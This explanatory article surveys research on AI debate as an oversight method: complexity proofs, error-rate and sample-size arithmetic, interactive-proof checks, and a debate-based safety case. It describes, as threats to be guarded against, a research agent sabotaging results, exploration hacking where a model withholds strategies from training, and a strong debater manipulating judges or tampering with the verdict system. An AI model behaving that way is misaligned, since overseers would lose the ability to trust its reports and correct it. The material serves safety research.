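Where the guarantee applies, being honest is the best strategy for each side on every question, whatever the other side does. Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can only request human judgments and can't examine how they are made. That proof assumes that every end point involves a different question. The assumption fails for five quotes about one trial, because checking the trial once settles all five.

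In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20.

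The method is an extreme form of narrowing. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads roughly 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The transcript can be enormous, but the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can find any mistake. The proof therefore leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic limits among their open problems.

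### Where ordinary evidence breaks the assumptions

The proofs don't carry over directly to quotes from articles and web pages. One reason is that the proofs need an agreed rule for combining sub-claims, under which correct answers to the parts always give the correct answer to the whole. "Most papers support it" isn't a reliable rule if 40 of the papers report the same trial. People who disagree about a factual question often also disagree about how to weigh the evidence, and then they won't agree on a rule.

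The judge must also be able to check one step without reading the rest. This is harder with sentences than with logic gates, because a sentence's meaning can depend on its context, while a logic gate means the same thing anywhere in a calculation. Whether "the supplement prevented colds" supports a step depends on the dose, the people in the trial and what the researchers counted as a cold, and some of these details may be in another document. Showing more context helps, but it gives the judge more to read.

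It is reasonable to require stability when evidence accumulates, and Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. However, some true claims can't meet this requirement. To establish who owns a painting, someone may need a document for every sale since 1930, and one forged receipt leaves a gap in the record. An honest proponent could lose that debate under a limit on sensitivity. The judge would do better to answer "not enough evidence", or to examine every receipt if the painting is valuable enough.

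An honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim correctly. If she relies on a search engine, it will sometimes fail to find the document she needs, and she may then lose despite being honest.

Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a debater can still be free to choose what else the judge learns, even when the debater's statements are accurate and the verdict is correct.

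### Which rules people have tried

Experimenters have tested quotas more than any other rule for several quotes. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both set length limits in their debates about hidden stories, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes as a common test setting. But they mainly compared debate with consultancy, so their results show little about how many quotes are best. The quotes in each debate also came from one reliable story, so debaters could not present five reports of one event as five independent sources.

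Barnes and Christiano tried structured narrowing in debates between people and describe the problems they ran into, but they give no figures for how often judges reached the right answer. They proposed a version for language models, in which a saved copy answers questions, as later work.

The closest thing to a test of joint summaries is the procedure in which two models work through their disagreement, and its results were mixed. But that procedure aimed at full agreement, and a summary that also lists what remains in dispute might work differently.

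Rules against repetition have so far been parts of larger systems. PROClaim uses a filter, for example, and Singha Roy and colleagues allow only one entry per finding, but we can't tell from either system's results how much the rule contributed.

When Irving spoke to AXRP in 2022, allowing a reply to every quote was still a plan. Making debaters name the original study behind each quote is also a proposal. Glazer and Rubinstein's rules, the feature debates and the protocols with proofs all come from mathematical models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether debates between real language models would need as few checks as their theory predicts.

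## Deciding whether the verdicts can be relied on

A finished protocol can accept a false claim or reject a true one. If it wrongly accepts that Supplement S halves the risk of a cold, people may waste money on the supplement. If it rejects a true claim, the user can usually look further, so the harm is often smaller. But a protocol that rejected every claim would be useless even though it never accepted a false one, so a developer has to measure both errors.

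### Two error rates

Let p be the share of claims that are true, t the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and f the share of false claims that the judge accepts. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that judges who see only the proponent's quote accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and that judges who also see counter-quotes accept 85% and 15%, respectively. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 claims.

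| Claims and evidence | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% true, proponent's quote only | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 92% | 86% |
| 80% true, with counter-quotes | 680 of 800 | 30 of 200 | 96% | 85% |
| 50% true, proponent's quote only | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 75% | 80% |
| 50% true, with counter-quotes | 425 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 85% | 85% |

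When 80% of the claims are true, counter-quotes halve the number of false claims that get through, but overall accuracy falls by a point. Whether they are worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which accuracy doesn't measure. Here they prevent 30 false acceptances and cause 40 extra rejections of true claims, so they are worth using if a false acceptance does at least a third more harm than a wrong rejection. When half the claims are true, they prevent 75 false acceptances and cause only 25 extra rejections.

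Most of the experiments with human judges used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their accuracy figures don't apply directly to an assistant whose claims are mostly true. If researchers report the rates t and f separately, a developer can recalculate accuracy for a different mix of true and false claims. But those rates may shift with the mix, because a judge who notices that most claims are true may become less careful. It is therefore safer to test with a realistic mix.

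Researchers also need to report undecided verdicts separately. Chowdhury and colleagues counted "inconclusive" as "supported", which can only raise t and f, while counting it as a rejection can only lower them.

### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose one group of people judges claims from the proponent's quote alone and another group also sees counter-quotes, and that their true accuracies are 75% and 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must make about

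(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 judgments.

Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85% takes about 250 verdicts in each group. Michael and colleagues found a gap of that size with 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people.

Sample size has to be calculated separately for each error rate. If one in five claims is false, detecting a fall from 30% to 15% in the share of false claims accepted takes about 600 claims per group, 120 of them false. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of true claims accepted takes about 850 claims per group, 680 of them true. A test with 600 claims per group would therefore probably detect that counter-quotes reduce the acceptance of false claims, but about a third of the time it would miss that they also reduce the acceptance of true ones.

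These figures hold only if the judgments are independent. If 20 people judge each claim, they will tend to make the same mistakes on the hard ones, so the test needs more judgments. Having both groups judge the same claims removes much of this problem, but if the test used only a few dozen claims, the result may still not apply to others.

Showing that a judge has a very low error rate takes many test claims. If a judge accepts none of 300 false claims, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 false claims with none accepted.

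### What to compare the protocol with

A fair test needs two comparison groups. One should see quotes from one side only, but as many as the full exchange contains, since otherwise the extra text could explain any improvement. The other should have no debaters and search freely for the same length of time. If these two groups and the debate group each made 1,090 judgments, at the 11 minutes that Rahman and colleagues' sessions took, the test would take about 600 hours of judging, which an AI company can afford.

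When the judge is a model, the developer should compare debate with repeated readings of the evidence on the same budget, since a vote of five readings did as well as the combined procedure with the Tribunal. A single judge without debaters is also a useful comparison. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding deliberate sabotage in AI safety research, and debate did little or no better than a lone judge. Splitting the work among many agents, each looking for one kind of sabotage, beat the lone judge by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but even that gain was within the noise.

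The developer should also run each exchange a second time with the order of the two sides swapped and report how many verdicts change.

The claims must be new to the judge. A human judge may remember a news story about a claim, and a model may have read a fact-checker's published verdict during training. The developer should test the protocol on claims that nobody used while adjusting it, including some that became checkable only after the model's training ended. Some of the false claims should have long, complicated arguments behind them, because a test with only short exchanges can't reveal obfuscated arguments.

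### Checking as an interactive proof

Tests of this kind measure average error rates. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, look for a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim, however cleverly a model defends it. In an interactive proof, an idea from the theory of computation, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes. As in consultancy, there is no opponent, but only passed checks count as evidence, however persuasive the model's writing is.

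The main example tests a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records. If a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, drawing the requirement that covers those two sessions exposes the conflict, whatever the model outputs. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw from a list of J requirements has at least a 1/J chance of finding one.

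The analysis uses two bounds for each round. Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let e be the highest probability that the person carries it out wrongly. In the worst case, a check that goes wrong always passes. A false claim therefore passes a round with a probability of at most

q + e(1 − q).

For example, a randomized test for matrix multiplication catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so q = 0.5. If the person makes a mistake in at most 5% of checks, a false claim has at most a 52.5% chance of passing one round.

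True claims can fail too, because the model may cite the wrong record or the person may misread the right one. If the model answers adequately at least 98% of the time, and the person reads adequate answers correctly at least 95% of the time, a true claim passes a round at least 93% of the time (0.98 × 0.95). The judge rejects a claim at the first failed check, so requiring more checks makes the judge less likely to accept any claim, true or false.

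| Checks a claim must pass | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 93% |
| 3 | 14% | 81% |
| 5 | 4% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 49% |

Five checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, but may reject three in ten true claims. Both figures get worse when the person checking is tired. If that person makes mistakes in 15% of checks, the risk of accepting a false claim after five checks rises to 6%, and 40% of true claims may be rejected.

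Smaller checks can help if they are much easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues give an example, with assumed levels of difficulty, in which five random checks of a matrix product meet the targets for both errors, while computing the whole product with the same total effort does not. But splitting a task does not guarantee reliable verdicts. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

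The bounds don't require errors in different rounds to be independent, but they must hold after every possible dialogue. This limits how freely the judge can follow up suspicions, since the model's answers may influence those questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep some checks random. If the judge runs the matrix test in half the rounds and asks whatever seems useful in the others, the free questions don't count toward the guarantee. The claim must then pass 12 rounds instead of five to keep the risk below 5%, and a true claim's guaranteed chance of acceptance drops to 42%.

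The hardest part is to justify q, the lowest probability that a search will find a conflict if one exists. Even for a schedule with 100 requirements, if there may be only one conflict, it takes 299 random draws with replacement to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Checking all 100 once would be quicker, but most claims backed by quotes have no such list to check. Nobody can name in advance every document that might show a trial of Supplement S to be misleading, or justify a minimum probability that a search will find one. Counting how many planted false claims the opponent refutes gives only an average rate, and a trained proponent may learn to make false claims that the opponent refutes less often.

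The bound on human error is just as demanding, because it must hold for the particular answer the person has just read. A judge does not meet it if they err in only 5% of checks overall but always err when a page looks like a medical journal. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't measure human reliability, because they used a second model as the verifier. Answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

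### A safety case built on debate

Some uses of debate can tolerate errors as long as a few errors would not do serious harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Irving and a colleague (2025) try to show when this would be true. A safety case gives the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs is about a research agent that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the company's work, for example by reporting false results.

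The agent, trained through debate to be honest, works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The developer then has to defend four claims.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to its best | Evidence that the model isn't holding back strong arguments |
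| Models that play this well give mostly correct answers | Rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, conclusions that survive small errors, and judges without large systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low after training | Debate and retraining continue while the company uses the model |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions do little damage |

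The concern behind the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a successful strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, an opponent might never use a certain kind of counter-quote, to keep it hidden from people. Its win rate would level off, and training would look finished. One suggested test is to keep training one debater against a fixed copy of the other. If the fixed copy's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

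The second claim is hard to test directly because people can't check most of the answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a complete debate that explores every argument and every reply, with a judge for each branch. This debate would be too large to run, but the developer must show that real debates give nearly the same answers as it would, and that its answers would be mostly true. Prover-estimator debate is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, but it lets a debater use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Some truths may also be hard to establish by step-by-step argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work.

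A model simulates the human judges, so the developer needs evidence that both the people's judgments and the simulation are reliable. Trial debates on questions with known answers can provide some of this evidence. Buhl and colleagues warn that good results in a field like mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

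The fourth claim has to hold even if the agent uses its remaining errors as harmfully as it can. If the agent takes 2,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad, the developer would have to show that 20 bad actions, chosen to work together, could not do unacceptable damage.

The company tests the final paper more strictly, debating it several times and using it only if it passes every time. Like a long series of human checks, this can reject sound papers. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time, independently, it passes ten in a row only about 60% of the time. Repetition also doesn't help with a flaw that the judge overlooks every time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. Cherry-picked quotes can mislead in this way, so a debate with quotes would have to cover whether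 the evidence is a fair selection as well as whether each statement is true.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anybody can yet make a strong safety argument this way, but they hope better techniques will change that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that developers tend to construct them after building a system, to justify releasing it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly here, because the sketch includes retraining during use. A developer of a quote protocol could still follow those industries by listing the harm that wrong verdicts might do before choosing how many false acceptances to allow.

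### Irving and Yudkowsky on much stronger models

The safety case covers a system only slightly more capable than people, and several of its steps assume that the system isn't extremely superhuman. Irving discussed what might happen if systems became more capable than that with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans for making advanced AI safe, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript* that they began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject.

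Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, debate will fail along with the other methods such institutions might use.

One reason for this pessimism is that a much stronger debater might win by means unrelated to the claim, such as manipulating the judge or interfering with the computer that records the verdict. A low error rate with weaker models would not rule this out, because those models could not have done it.

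In a separate interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale" and described obfuscated arguments as a still unsolved problem for debate. He also said that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens of points. We can therefore learn little from current experiments about debates between much stronger systems.

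He is also wary of assuming that good behaviour carries over to new situations. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which he worked on around 2022, had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A debater that is honest about drug trials might likewise be dishonest about kinds of question its training didn't cover.

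Irving wants to study the obstacles before stronger models arrive. Resolution, the research organisation he cofounded, plans to build these obstacles into small experiments and mathematical models, find out which debate rules still work, and share the results with AI companies. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree more about whether people can fix debate than about how well it works now. It would support Irving's view if honest debaters kept winning under some protocol over dozens of turns, even when researchers planted flaws that neither side could locate. That result would not rule out a debater winning by attacking the judge.
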